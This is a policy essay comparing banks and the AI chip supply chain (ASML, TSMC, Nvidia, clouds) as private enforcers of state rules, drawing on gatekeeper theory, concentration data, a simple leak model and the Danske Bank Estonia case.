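# Banks and the AI Chip Supply Chain as Points of Private Enforcement

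## How private firms become enforcers, and why their number matters

Governments enforce many of their rules through private companies. The law requires banks to check who their customers are, airlines to check the names of their passengers, and sellers of advanced chips to check where the chips are going. Deputization is the legal duty on private firms to screen, record, report or refuse customers on the state's behalf. Banks have had such duties for decades, and some researchers and officials now want similar ones for the firms that supply computing power for artificial intelligence.

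Banking has tens of thousands of institutions, while the most advanced chips depend on one maker of the key manufacturing machine, very few factories, a few chip designers and a handful of very large data-centre companies. Each stage of this chip supply chain could be an enforcement chokepoint, a point in a network that most traffic must pass, where a state can apply a rule to everyone who depends on it. Having so few firms might make private enforcement easier, but it might also make capture more likely, where a rule or its enforcement is steered away from its public purpose.

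### A bank and a chip seller

When a company applies to open a bank account, the bank runs know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who the customer is, who owns it and what it wants the account for. The bank also keeps records, monitors payments and reports any it finds suspicious to the authorities. Normally, no official meets the customer. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the standards for these duties, and states write those standards into their own law. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) cites the duties of banks and airlines as precedents for its proposal that companies renting out computing power act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

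Suppose a distributor in Southeast Asia orders two thousand accelerators (chips built for the calculations that train and run AI models) from an American designer. The designer has to check the buyer against the Entity List, on which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) names organizations that may not receive controlled US technology without a licence. It also has to consider where the chips will end up, since the distributor may be buying for a listed organization. BIS can add to these duties at short notice by sending an "is informed" letter, which requires a company to get a licence before supplying a named customer or item. If the designer misses a front company, or chooses not to look for one, the result is diversion, in which controlled goods reach a user or a use that the rules forbid.

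Banks and chip sellers have similar formal duties, but a bank sees its customer's payments month after month, while a chip seller sees an order and a delivery address before the chips go into someone else's building.

### From lithography machines to AI developers

Accelerators pass through several companies' hands before anyone trains a model on them, and each company could carry some of the duty.

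The chain starts with lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that do this with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Nikon and Canon also make lithography equipment, but neither has brought EUV to market, according to *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025), a study by the OECD, a policy organisation of mostly rich countries. ASML supplies every manufacturer of AI accelerators.

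The machines go to fabs, the factories of companies called foundries, which manufacture chips that others have designed. TSMC, of Taiwan, took 70.4% of foundry revenue in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 7.1% for Samsung and 5.2% for China's SMIC, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). Counterpoint Research, a market analyst, put TSMC's share at 73% in the second quarter of 2026, using a somewhat different definition of the market. Both figures cover every kind of chip, including cheap ones that no export rule restricts. Only three companies can now manufacture chips of the newest "2nm" generation. Intel and Samsung both brought theirs to market in early 2026, ahead of TSMC's first such device, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). For AI accelerators, the number of manufacturers is closer to one. The OECD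 cites a 2024 statement by TSMC's leadership that 99% of the world's accelerators use the company's technology.

An accelerator also cannot work without high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory and processor into one working part. TSMC does about 90% of this packaging. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a working paper that measures every layer on one scale, is the source for both figures.

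Nvidia, which designs its chips and leaves the manufacturing to others, supplies roughly 86% of accelerators. It holds part of that share because developers have written their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's own software environment, and moving them to another chip takes time. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and finds that together they account for the large majority of AI computing capacity. China is starting to look like a separate market. The OECD reports estimates for 2025 that put Nvidia's share of accelerators there at 54% and Huawei's at 28%.

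Server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Foxconn then build the accelerators into racks. The OECD includes this step in the supply chain and observes that each level often has only a few suppliers, but it gives no market shares for server makers. Many buyers deal with a server maker and never with the chip designer.

Most racks go to hyperscale clouds, the few companies that rent out computing power from very large data centres worldwide. Amazon held 28% of the cloud market at the end of 2025, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* puts their combined share at 67% by the second quarter of 2026, though it may not measure quite the same spending. Cloud revenue includes much ordinary data storage, so ownership of AI chips is the better guide. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google,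 Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

AI developers are at the far end of the chip supply chain. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Eight of the 47 each offered the best performance available at one or more price levels.

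The last column of the table below gives the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the usual measure of concentration. It is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

| Layer | Firms that matter | Largest shares | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | 1 | ASML 100% (Akimitsu, 2026) | 10,000 |
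| Foundries | 3 at the leading edge | TSMC 70.4%, Samsung 7.1%, SMIC 5.2% of all foundry revenue (Evertiq, Q4 2025) | about 5,030, from these shares |
| Accelerator designers | 5 | Nvidia about 86% (Akimitsu, 2025 figures) | at least 7,400, from this share |
| Server makers | several | no comparable figure | none |
| Clouds | 3 by revenue, 5 by AI chips owned | Amazon 28%, Microsoft 21%, Google 14% (TechInsights, Q4 2025) | 1,410 |
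| AI developers | 47, of which 8 at the frontier | largest provider 19% of usage on one platform (Akimitsu, July 2026) | about 1,150 |

Concentration is mild among AI developers and cloud providers but severe among the makers of chips and chipmaking machines. Akimitsu argues that a chokepoint gets its force from the supplier's ability to refuse to sell, which is what governments ask of the firms they deputize. A price increase raises the cost of the finished product only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If a part makes up 1% of the cost of a server and its price doubles, the server costs about 1% more. If the supplier withholds the part, the server can't be built.

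Google appears in three of the rows because it designs accelerators, runs a cloud and trains models. Companies also invest across rows, as Nvidia has in the cloud company CoreWeave and ASML has in the French developer Mistral. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organizations, and describes the result as a network with loops rather than a chain with a clear top and bottom. Because the search started from 36 model developers, the map is a better guide to their dealings than to the makers of chip equipment. A firm that supplies itself has no outside customer to check. To address this risk, Heim and colleagues argue that an AI company should not escape the rules by classing its computing as internal use.

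### When a gatekeeper can do the job

A gatekeeper is a firm that can prevent another party's wrongdoing by withholding its goods or services. The term owes its place in legal theory to Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, who asked when the law should punish people who neither commit misconduct nor chiefly profit from it but could have stopped it. Kraakman had accountants and lawyers in mind. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, later took the same framework to internet companies and sets out its four conditions, which in plain words are:

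1. The misconduct is serious, and the penalties that a state can realistically impose on the wrongdoer do not deter it.
2. Private firms have too little reason of their own to stop it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whoever else the wrongdoer could turn to.
4. Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent customers, who put up with the delays and the suspicion.

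Chip exports plausibly meet the first two conditions. A foreign buyer may be beyond the reach of American prosecutors, and a chip company has an obvious incentive to sell. The number of firms matters for the third condition. An auditor who refuses to approve a company's accounts may achieve little if the company can hire another, but a fab that ASML refuses cannot buy EUV machines from anyone else. Having few firms helps least with the fourth condition, because a monopolist may know no more than anyone else about what a customer's customer is doing.

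How a firm detects misconduct depends on its role. Kraakman distinguished between whistleblowers, who alert the authorities, bouncers, who turn away parties that fail some simple test, and chaperones, who know a client well enough to watch and influence its conduct over time. A bank that reports a suspicious payment is a whistleblower. A chip designer that checks a customer's name against the Entity List is a bouncer, but the check works only if the name identifies the real buyer. A cloud provider could come closer to being a chaperone because it has a continuing relationship with its customer.

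Zittrain's history also shows how liability can backfire. In 1991 a US court rejected a defamation claim against the online service CompuServe because it believed the company could not screen what users uploaded. Four years later another court applied a stricter standard to Prodigy, a rival that did screen, and conceded that Prodigy might now choose to screen less. Congress soon overrode the Prodigy decision, but any firm whose liability grows with what it knows has an incentive to know less. A chip seller that never asks about the end user is in CompuServe's position.

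*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) raises a broader objection. Gatekeeper liability supplements direct penalties on wrongdoers and their companies, so its defenders need to show that the combination deters misconduct at lower cost than the alternatives. That requires many conditions to hold at once, which is hard to establish. Adding a new duty to existing ones is even harder to justify because they interact. The objection seems right about the difficulty of proof, but it has less force where direct penalties barely exist, as with a foreign buyer who will never be brought to court.

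*The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo 2020, Virginia Law Review) argues that the practice has moved on from accountants and lawyers. US agencies now order some of the largest companies in the economy to police other businesses. American Express has to monitor independent debt collectors, BP has to audit the operators of offshore platforms, and Facebook has to watch over app developers. These "enforcer-firms" write a right of inspection into their contracts, and they pressure or drop a partner that breaks the rules. Van Loo attributes their strength to who pays whom. American Express has power over a debt collector because the collector needs its business, whereas Facebook's auditor is timid because Facebook pays it and can replace it.

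In the AI supply chain, enforcers such as ASML, Nvidia and cloud providers would often be policing customers who pay them, rather than firms they pay. A sole supplier still has the power that Van Loo describes, because its customers cannot go elsewhere, but its lack of rivals does not reduce its incentive to sell. American Express gives up very little when it drops a debt collector, whereas a chip designer that turns away a buyer loses the sale.

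Van Loo worries most about accountability, because courts rarely review such arrangements and the public cannot comment on them as it would on a formal regulation. One advantage is that the agency already supervises the big company, so it does not need to build oversight of a new profession. He does not endorse the model because he considers it too new for firm conclusions.

### What a state gains from a hub

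States can also use their authority over private firms against rivals, as *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains. Global networks of money and information tend to develop hubs, which have far more connections than other nodes. A state with authority over a hub can see the traffic passing through it and so learn what rivals are doing (the *panopticon effect*). It can also cut rivals off (the *chokepoint effect*).

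To gain either, the state needs legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let it use that jurisdiction. Farrell and Newman test this on two cases. In financial messaging, which banks use to send each other payment instructions, the United States and its allies could compel the hub to hand over information and to exclude others, as long as they agreed with each other. On the internet, the United States could gather information on its own, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other states be cut off. Farrell and Newman suggest that dollar clearing and supply chains work in a similar way. If so, Washington is in the strongest position with Nvidia, an American company, and depends more on allied governments when dealing with ASML and TSMC.

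Other scholars doubt that such power lasts. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whom Farrell and Newman set out to answer, held that networks have several possible hubs and that unequal dependence tends to even out as others fill the gaps. Huawei's 28% share of the Chinese accelerator market is at least consistent with that view, but ASML's position so far is not.

### Two kinds of capture

Capture can run in either direction between the firm and the state.

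A firm captures its regulator when it gets rules written, softened or left unenforced for its own benefit. Even a strict rule can benefit the largest company by keeping out smaller rivals that cannot afford to follow it. The economist Luigi Zingales, whose work Akimitsu draws on, argues that a company which dominates its market can afford to seek political influence and has good reason to do so, since that influence helps protect its dominance. OECD economists similarly fear that AI companies active in several layers could shape regulation through undue influence.

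A government, or the people who lead it, captures a firm when it uses the firm's power to refuse for purposes the rule was not meant to serve. Officials might reward a company that has done them a favour, cut off a critic, or trade a licence for an unrelated concession. This kind of capture is harder to recognise because a deputized firm is supposed to obey the government. Outsiders may struggle to judge whether an order still serves the rule's purpose if the stated purpose is national security and the reasons are secret. Both kinds of capture can also occur in a single bargain, in which the company gets its permission and the politician gets something in return.

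With these definitions it is possible to put the two rival hypotheses about concentration.

One view is that private enforcement works better with fewer firms. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that monitoring and controlling the output of high-end AI chips is feasible because a small number of fabs produce virtually all of them, and that it would become much harder if production spread out. When there are few companies, a regulator can know each one well, and the companies can afford serious compliance departments (Nvidia's gross margin is above 70%). Firms in a crowded market are tempted to relax their checks because customers they refuse can go to a laxer competitor, but a firm with no close competitor does not face that pressure.

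According to the second view, enforcement by private firms is more dangerous when there are few of them. A government can fine or close one bank among thousands, but it cannot credibly threaten to shut down the only supplier of something the whole economy needs, and the supplier knows this. Three companies can also agree on a lobbying position more easily than ten thousand can. A president can privately pressure the head of Nvidia, but not every bank in the world. And when one firm supplies the whole market, a single bad bargain or honest mistake affects every customer at once.

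The first hypothesis concerns the risk that goods reach people whom the rule excludes, and the second concerns the risk that the rule or its enforcement changes. A low rate of smuggling would not rule out the second, because a chokepoint could keep goods from everyone the rule excludes and still serve the wrong ends.

### A small model of leaks

Some arithmetic makes the first hypothesis more precise. The example below uses invented numbers and assumes that gatekeepers fail independently.

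Suppose an evader needs only one lax gatekeeper among *n*, and each is lax with probability *p*. The chance that all of them are strict is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one is lax is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 10,000 banks independently has a 0.1% chance of being lax, the chance that at least one is lax is about 99.995%. With three suppliers and a 5% chance for each, it is about 14%, even though each supplier is fifty times as likely to be lax as each bank. To bring the figure for banks down to 14%, each bank's chance of being lax would have to be only about 1 in 65,000, which no supervisor could count on.

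This is the chance that a lax bank exists, and the evader still has to find it. Suppose the evader tries banks at random, and that one refusal in twenty leads to a report that ends the search. The chance of reaching a lax bank before a report falls to about 2%. The same reporting does almost nothing to the three suppliers, where the figure goes from 14.3% to 13.6%, because the evader makes so few attempts. So a duty to report is worth far more in an industry with many firms than in one with few. (An evader who hears from others which bank is lax skips the search, and is back near the first figure.)

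The result changes when an evader has to get past several gatekeepers in turn, such as a designer, a server maker and a data-centre operator who each examine the same sale. If each is independently lax 20% of the time, the chance that all three are lax is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Three mediocre checks in sequence therefore stop an evader more often than three fairly good suppliers do when the evader needs only one of them to be lax.

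Some layers of the supply chain are alternatives rather than successive checks. Someone who wants computing power can buy accelerators, buy finished servers or rent from a cloud, and needs only one of these to work. With three separate routes, each with three such checks, the chance of getting through at least one is about 2.4%. Resale opens further routes, so *The Closing Window* treats new production as considerably easier to track than chips already sold and distributed.

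The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the model, and the second hypothesis is in effect an objection to it. Two of the three gatekeepers may belong to the same company, or one government may put pressure on all three. If each is still lax 20% of the time overall, but on 10% of occasions a single official persuades all three to look away together, the chance of getting past all three rises from 0.8% to about 10%. If shared pressure accounts for all of the laxness, the chance rises to 20%, and the second and third checks add nothing.

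## Banks: many institutions and a few dollar-clearing hubs

Unlike the AI supply chain, banking gives a company thousands of institutions to choose from when it wants to move money, and if one turns it away, another may accept it. But most of these institutions cannot deliver US dollars on their own. They rely on correspondent banks, which hold accounts for other banks and make payments for them, and relatively few correspondent banks clear dollars.

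### Counting the banks

About 11,000 institutions use SWIFT, according to a committee of central banks (CPMI, 2023). SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative whose network carries most payment instructions between banks, and its user count is the best guide to the number of banks that deal across borders. The count includes brokers, fund managers and some ordinary companies, and it excludes many small lenders that never send money abroad. Including those lenders would bring the total to tens of thousands of institutions.

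The rules are just as widespread. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to the FATF's standards, a set of 40 recommendations described in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). Banks report suspicious activity to a national financial intelligence unit, and 166 of these units share information through the Egmont Group. Banks in Tallinn and Lima therefore have similar duties but answer to different officials, who may differ greatly in skill and determination.

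Dollar clearing is concentrated in fewer institutions than banking as a whole. The dollar accounted for 50.9% of the value of transfers through SWIFT in December 2022, followed by the euro at 27.3%, according to CPMI figures. Many large dollar payments settle through CHIPS, a private clearing system in the United States. CHIPS had 42 participants in April 2026, down from 52 in 2011, according to The Clearing House's *CHIPS® Network Volume and Value Statistics* (2026). Over roughly the same period, its average daily value rose from $1.61 trillion to $2.01 trillion. It handled a daily record of $2.97 trillion on 28 November 2025 (The Clearing House, 2025).

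CHIPS has 42 participants, or one for about every 260 institutions on SWIFT. This ratio somewhat exaggerates the concentration, because banks can also settle dollars through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system, and through a smaller offshore system in Hong Kong. Even so, a bank in most of the world needs an American clearing bank that is willing to serve it, directly or through another bank, before its customers can pay in dollars. If it loses its clearing bank, it can try the others.

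### One payment in dollars

Suppose an importer in Ghana owes $80,000 to a tile manufacturer in Vietnam. Neither company is American, and neither bank has an account at the Federal Reserve. Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada (2023), in *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System*, describe how such a payment works:

1. The Ghanaian bank takes $80,000 from the importer's account and sends a SWIFT message to its correspondent, a US bank where it keeps dollars of its own.
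2. The US bank deducts the sum from the Ghanaian bank's account and passes it through CHIPS or Fedwire to a second US bank, where the Vietnamese bank keeps its dollars.
3. The second US bank adds the sum to the Vietnamese bank's account and notifies it.
4. The Vietnamese bank credits the manufacturer.

The payment is made through entries in the books of four banks and one clearing system, and no money leaves the United States. If the Ghanaian and Vietnamese banks use the same US correspondent, only three banks are involved, and the payment is an entry in that correspondent's own ledger. If the Ghanaian bank has no US correspondent, it has to go through another bank that does, which makes the chain longer.

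Each institution sees a different part of the payment.

| Institution | Knows directly | Learns from the payment message | Can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghanaian bank | The importer, its owners and its past payments | The manufacturer's name, country and bank | The importer's payments |
| First US bank | The Ghanaian bank and the pattern of its traffic | The names of both companies, the amount and the stated purpose | This payment, or the Ghanaian bank's whole account |
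| Second US bank | The Vietnamese bank and the pattern of its traffic | The same details | This payment, or the Vietnamese bank's whole account |
| Vietnamese bank | The manufacturer, its owners and its past payments | The importer's name, country and bank | The manufacturer's receipts |
| SWIFT | Which banks send messages to which | The contents of the messages | A bank's access to the network |

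The US banks are the enforcement chokepoint, and unlike any seller of goods, they can freeze money mid-transfer. When the US Treasury has put one of the parties on a sanctions list, the bank holds the funds, and the owner cannot access them until the Treasury decides what happens next.

But these banks also know the least about the two companies. Cipriani and colleagues explain that anti-money-laundering rules normally require a correspondent to investigate the bank it serves, but not that bank's customers. The correspondent must also monitor the bank's transactions for signs that the risk has changed. If the importer is a front for somebody else, the first US bank sees a plausible name and purpose. Only the Ghanaian bank has met the importer or asked who owns it.

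Even the Ghanaian bank has limited information. A bank in the middle of a payment chain may know only who sent it the money and who receives it next, according to Bruun & Hjejle's *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank’s Estonian branch* (2018), a law firm's investigation for the Danish bank. It rarely knows enough to establish that the money came from a crime. The law therefore requires banks to report suspicions and leaves the proof to the authorities, who can question people and ask foreign governments for records.

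SWIFT's messages are valuable to a government that can read them, even though SWIFT holds no money. From October 2001 the US Treasury secretly ordered SWIFT to hand over messages from its American data centre to trace the financing of terrorism. The first demands covered every message from a given period. Farrell and Newman call this kind of surveillance through a hub the panopticon effect. After newspapers exposed the programme in 2006, European pressure led to limits on how Washington could use the data. SWIFT also began to process European traffic separately, outside US jurisdiction, which reduced what the US could monitor.

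SWIFT has been slower to cut banks off. From 2004 onward, human rights groups asked it to disconnect banks that belonged to Myanmar's military rulers, and it refused, saying that no EU law restricted their access. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, it disconnected seven Russian banks, again leaving the decision to governments.

### How the hubs pass their duties on

The Bank Secrecy Act required American banks to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, but from 1972 to 1985 regulators did not enforce the reporting rules and few banks complied, according to Egan and Heim. In 1985 the Bank of Boston incurred a $500,000 penalty, and reporting across the industry rose sharply. Some customers responded by splitting large transactions into amounts below the threshold, a practice called structuring, which Congress later made a crime.

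The rise in reports is much stronger evidence that banks were complying than that they were catching launderers. Still, the effect was strikingly large for a fine that a large bank could easily afford. Other banks presumably learned from the fine that the government had started to check. HSBC's 2012 settlement suggests that the government finds it harder to give such a warning when the offender is a very large bank.

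The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Correspondent Banking and "De-Risking" Issues* (2022) describes how American law now extends the same logic to banks outside the United States. A US bank that holds an account for a foreign bank must keep records of who owns that bank and make sure it is not a shell with no real business. Under a 1996 regulation called the travel rule, banks must pass certain information along with each wire transfer so that investigators can trace the payment. If the Treasury finds that a foreign bank is a serious money-laundering concern, it can forbid US banks to hold accounts for it. Since a 2020 change in the law, American officials can also demand records of any account at a foreign bank that has a correspondent account in the United States, including records kept abroad, and the secrecy laws of the bank's own country are not a sufficient excuse for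 refusing.

A correspondent bank may also be liable for violations by the banks it serves, so it asks them about their customers, monitoring and controls, and closes the account if the answers are unsatisfactory. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, has written a standard questionnaire for these checks. Pressure on a few dozen American clearing banks therefore reaches thousands of banks that no American regulator supervises.

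These clearing banks resemble Van Loo's enforcer-firms, except that the banks they police pay them, as Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia. A clearing bank may therefore be lenient with a big, profitable client. But a small bank in a poor country brings in little revenue and costs about as much to check as a large one. If a mistake could lead to a heavy fine, closing the account is cheaper, a practice the banking industry calls de-risking. As a result, clearing banks may refuse too many small customers, while a chip company with an order for two thousand accelerators is tempted to accept a customer it should refuse.

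In 2016 the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, advised them to reassess foreign banks individually and to give any they dropped time to find another correspondent. The Office did not relax the banks' underlying duties, and the Congressional Research Service considers it unclear whether the advice changed anything.

### The retreat of correspondent banks

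In *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, a study for the Bank for International Settlements, Rice and von Peter (2020) found that the number of active correspondents fell by 20% between 2011 and 2018, even as the value of payments grew. The number of corridors, or pairs of countries with a direct link, fell from 10,800 to 9,800.

The study uses counts of SWIFT payment messages among more than 200 countries and territories. A bank counts as an active correspondent once for each corridor in which it has sent or received messages. A bank that works in ten corridors therefore counts ten times, and if it withdraws from three, the total falls by three even though no bank has closed. CPMI's regional counts of active correspondents for 2022 add up to about 125,000, more than eleven times the number of institutions on the network.

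Some of the growth in payments may reflect longer chains of correspondent banks. If a payment that once went through two correspondents now goes through three, SWIFT carries an extra message for the same money. Rice and von Peter could not separate this effect from real growth because their data did not show complete chains.

The two economists ran a regression on each country's percentage loss of links from 2012 to 2018 to find out why some countries lost more than others. Countries that the FATF had repeatedly listed as high-risk lost about 20 to 25 percentage points more than others. Perceived corruption was the most reliable risk measure, but its effect was modest, with about 4% more links lost for every 20 points on the index. Economic growth and trade helped countries keep their links. Years under US sanctions had no clear effect, partly because a few long-sanctioned countries, such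 as Congo and South Sudan, gained correspondents. They call the analysis preliminary, and a comparison between countries cannot show why any particular bank cut its links.

Banks cite money as much as law when explaining why they ended relationships. In a 2017 survey by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, about 40% of banks cited a change in business strategy, about a third cited poor returns (including the cost of the required checks), and 22% cited compliance or reputation. These categories overlap, since a rule that makes checks expensive also makes a small client unprofitable. Enforcement probably caused a substantial part of the retreat, but not all of it.

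The decline continued after the study ended. By 2022 the number of active correspondents was 19% below its 2011 level in Northern America and between 30% and 47% below it in every other region that CPMI reports. The number of dollar correspondents fell even more in almost every region, with the drop reaching 55% in Oceania. In Melanesia, which includes Papua New Guinea, Fiji and the Solomon Islands, it fell by 76%. CPMI's annual series ended with the 2022 data. *Engineering resilience* (2026), a trade commentary from Trade Treasury Payments, reports that the decline slowed in 2024 and 2025 while dollar clearing became concentrated in fewer institutions. That concentration would fit the falling number of CHIPS participants.

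A total loss of access remains rare. Most jurisdictions still had more than 100 active relationships, according to CPMI's *New correspondent banking data*, an earlier release in the series, but some have far fewer. The Financial Stability Board's *FSB Action Plan to Assess and Address the Decline in Correspondent Banking* (2019) counted 24 jurisdictions with 20 or fewer foreign correspondents for dollars in 2018, up from 21 two years earlier. Cabo Verde, an island state off West Africa, had 16 in 2017. In such countries, losing one or two more correspondents could make it more expensive for migrants to send money home, or stop some of it from arriving through banks at all.

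De-risking can also make enforcement worse. When a small bank loses its US correspondent, it usually finds a larger bank in its region to send payments on its behalf. The US clearing bank then deals with the regional bank and is one step further from the small bank and its customers. Other customers may leave banks for cash or cryptocurrency. In either case, the clearing bank has reduced its legal exposure but knows less about where the money comes from.

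### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

Danske Bank, the largest bank in Denmark, acquired its Estonian business in 2007 when it bought a Finnish bank. The Estonian business also served customers who lived outside Estonia, many of them from Russia and other former Soviet states. It had only 3,000 to 4,000 of these customers at any one time, compared with Danske's 2.7 million personal customers. From 2007 to 2015, about 10,000 such customers moved approximately €200 billion through the branch, mostly in dollars and euros.

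Nobody knows how much of the €200 billion was criminal. Bruun & Hjejle's investigators had examined about 6,200 customers by September 2018, starting with those who showed the most warning signs, and considered the vast majority suspicious. They expected a large part of the payments to be suspicious too, but did not estimate how much, because a suspicious customer may also make ordinary payments.

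The weakness began in 2008, when Danske dropped a plan to move its Baltic operations onto the group's IT system because of the cost. The branch therefore stayed outside the group's monitoring of customers and payments, and kept many of its records in Estonian or Russian, which made them harder for headquarters to check. Account managers in Tallinn monitored payments by hand and had far too many customers to do it properly. The investigators also reported 42 employees and agents to the Estonian authorities over suspicious activity, although they could not say how much actual collusion there had been.

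Between 2008 and 2016 the branch processed $160 billion through American banks for its non-resident customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty to Fraud on U.S. Banks*. The American banks asked about the branch's customers, monitoring and controls, as correspondents are supposed to. From at least February 2014, Danske knew that the truthful answers were bad and gave false ones. In December 2022 it pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit bank fraud for deceiving the American banks, and agreed to forfeit $2.059 billion, with credit for about $850 million in payments to other authorities. The charge shows how much the branch valued access to dollars, and how much the hub banks relied on a foreign bank's honesty for what they knew about the branch.

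Regulators had warned about the business several times by then. In 2007 Russia's central bank warned of possible tax evasion and money laundering worth billions of roubles a month. The same year, the Estonian financial supervisor issued a critical inspection report and ordered the business to examine new non-resident customers more closely and strengthen its internal procedures. The supervisor raised concerns with its Danish counterpart in 2012, and again in 2013 after the Russians sent a list of suspicious customers.

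A correspondent bank was the first to break off relations with Danske's Estonian branch. In June 2013 the bank, one of those that cleared dollars for the branch, told a member of Danske's Executive Board that it wanted to end the relationship because of money-laundering risks, and the account closed on 1 August. Bruun & Hjejle do not name the bank. They report that another correspondent then apparently agreed to extend its existing work for Danske to the Estonian branch, so the branch's customers could keep paying in dollars.

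The departure prompted a review at headquarters, where staff remarked that unusually high profit is often a warning sign. In October 2013 the chief executive asked for "a middle ground" on shrinking the business. Then, on 27 December, an employee in Tallinn sent managers a report accusing the branch, in its title, of knowingly dealing with criminals. Internal auditors visited in February 2014 and confirmed much of the problem. An employee told them that the branch did not identify the real owners of some accounts because the information could cause trouble for clients if Russian authorities asked for it. Danske stopped trading bonds for intermediaries with unknown clients, but some of these intermediaries kept making payments. Bruun & Hjejle found no evidence that the bank reported the whistleblower's findings to any regulator.

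The Estonian supervisor inspected the branch twice in 2014 and produced a highly critical report that December. The branch's remaining dollar correspondent banking ended in 2015. Danske began properly closing the business only after both of these events, in the second half of 2015, and closed the last accounts in early 2016, more than eight years after the first Russian warning.

### Many observers and many doors

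Danske's case contradicts a simple version of the argument for dispersion, that more observers make it more likely someone will catch the problem. At least six could observe the branch: a foreign central bank, two supervisors, a correspondent bank, an employee and the bank's auditors. For most of the period, they lacked independent information. Danske's headquarters was reassured by the minutes of a 2013 meeting with the Estonian supervisor, but the supervisor had relied on information from the branch.

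The Danish authority had a similar problem. By its own account (Danish FSA, 2019), it based its actions on Estonian assessments and on answers from Danske, some of which were wrong. EU law made Estonia responsible for money-laundering checks at the branch and Denmark responsible for the group as a whole. Estonia's central bank, Eesti Pank, notes in *Exceptional release of cross border payments made by banks in Estonia* that the Estonian supervisor informed Denmark of its findings five times between 2007 and 2014. According to the Danish FSA, two of those findings were reassuring. In 2009 the Estonians concluded that the branch had dealt properly with their earlier criticism, and in 2013 they reviewed the customers on the Russian list and found no significant breaches.

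The calculation of leaks in the opening section assumed that gatekeepers fail independently. In this case, several failed together because they all relied on the branch's description of itself. Those who did not fail had another source of information. The employee had looked up a customer's accounts in a British company register and found that they were false. The auditors travelled to Tallinn and opened the files. The branch could offer the correspondent explanations for the payments, but it could not hide them because they passed through the correspondent's own books.

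Having many institutions involved did make it hard to silence everyone. Danske's management could postpone a review, but it had no authority over Russia's central bank or an American clearing bank, and it could not undo what the employee had already written. If a single company had done the screening for the whole market, its decision to ignore the problem could have ended the matter.

A choice of correspondents protects an honest bank from one clearing bank's mistake, or from a government that improperly pressures that clearing bank. In 2013 it also protected the Estonian branch, because when one correspondent left for good reasons, another could take its place. The hubs became an effective chokepoint only in 2015, once the branch had no dollar correspondent left.

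Besides Danske's branch in Estonia, Eesti Pank singles out Versobank, a small bank there whose cross-border payments from 2013 to 2016 were large for its size. The European Central Bank withdrew Versobank's licence in March 2018. Closing one branch or one bank leaves thousands of others that can pass the money on. A clearing bank in New York can refuse any of them, but it has to know which one to refuse, and refusing a bank also cuts off its honest customers.

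## ASML: the only seller of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines

A chipmaker that cannot buy EUV machines from ASML has no other supplier, whereas another bank took over the work when Danske's Estonian branch lost a dollar correspondent in 2013. Since 2019 the Dutch government has used ASML's monopoly to keep the machines out of China, largely under pressure from the United States.

### What the machine does and who buys it

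A lithography machine shines light onto a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip, and projects a shrunken image onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The chipmaker etches the pattern, adds new material and repeats the process for the next layer. The finest line that a machine can print follows the Rayleigh criterion, a formula that appears in ASML's *Strategic report*, part of the company's annual report for 2025:

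CD = k₁ × λ / NA

In the equation CD = k₁λ/NA, CD is the width of the line, λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (the numerical aperture) describes how well the optics gather and focus light, and k₁ covers the rest of the process. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, called immersion machines, use 193-nanometre light and have a film of water between lens and wafer that raises their NA to about 1.35. EUV machines use 13.5-nanometre light, and most have an NA of 0.33. With the same k₁, an EUV machine can print lines about 3.5 times as fine.

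EUV light is hard to produce. The machine fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, creating a 200,000°C plasma, and focuses the light with mirrors that take months to make, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). A machine costs around $250 million. The most advanced ones weigh 180 tonnes and are about the size of a school bus.

Chipmakers can partly replace EUV with multi-patterning, which splits a dense layer into several coarser patterns and prints them one after another on a DUV machine. Each extra pass needs another mask and more processing, and reduces the share of chips that work. Refusing EUV machines to a country therefore makes its advanced chips scarcer and more expensive but does not stop their production. China's SMIC has made such chips on DUV machines.

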